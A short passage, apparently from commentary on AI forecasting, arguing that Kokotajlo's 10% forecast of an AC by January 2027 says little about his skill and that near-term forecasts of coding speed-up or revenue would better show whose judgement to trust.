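Another commenter thought it was healthy for a group to hold differing views, and suggested scrutinising the other forecasters if one of them did much better on near-term questions. The authors' current forecasts are poorly suited to that comparison. Kokotajlo's forecast of a 10% chance of an AC by January 2027 will resolve soon, but if none arrives, he will score barely better than someone who said 20% and slightly worse than a sceptic who said 1%. Probabilistic forecasts of the next year's coding speed-up or revenue would show much sooner whose judgement deserves more weight.
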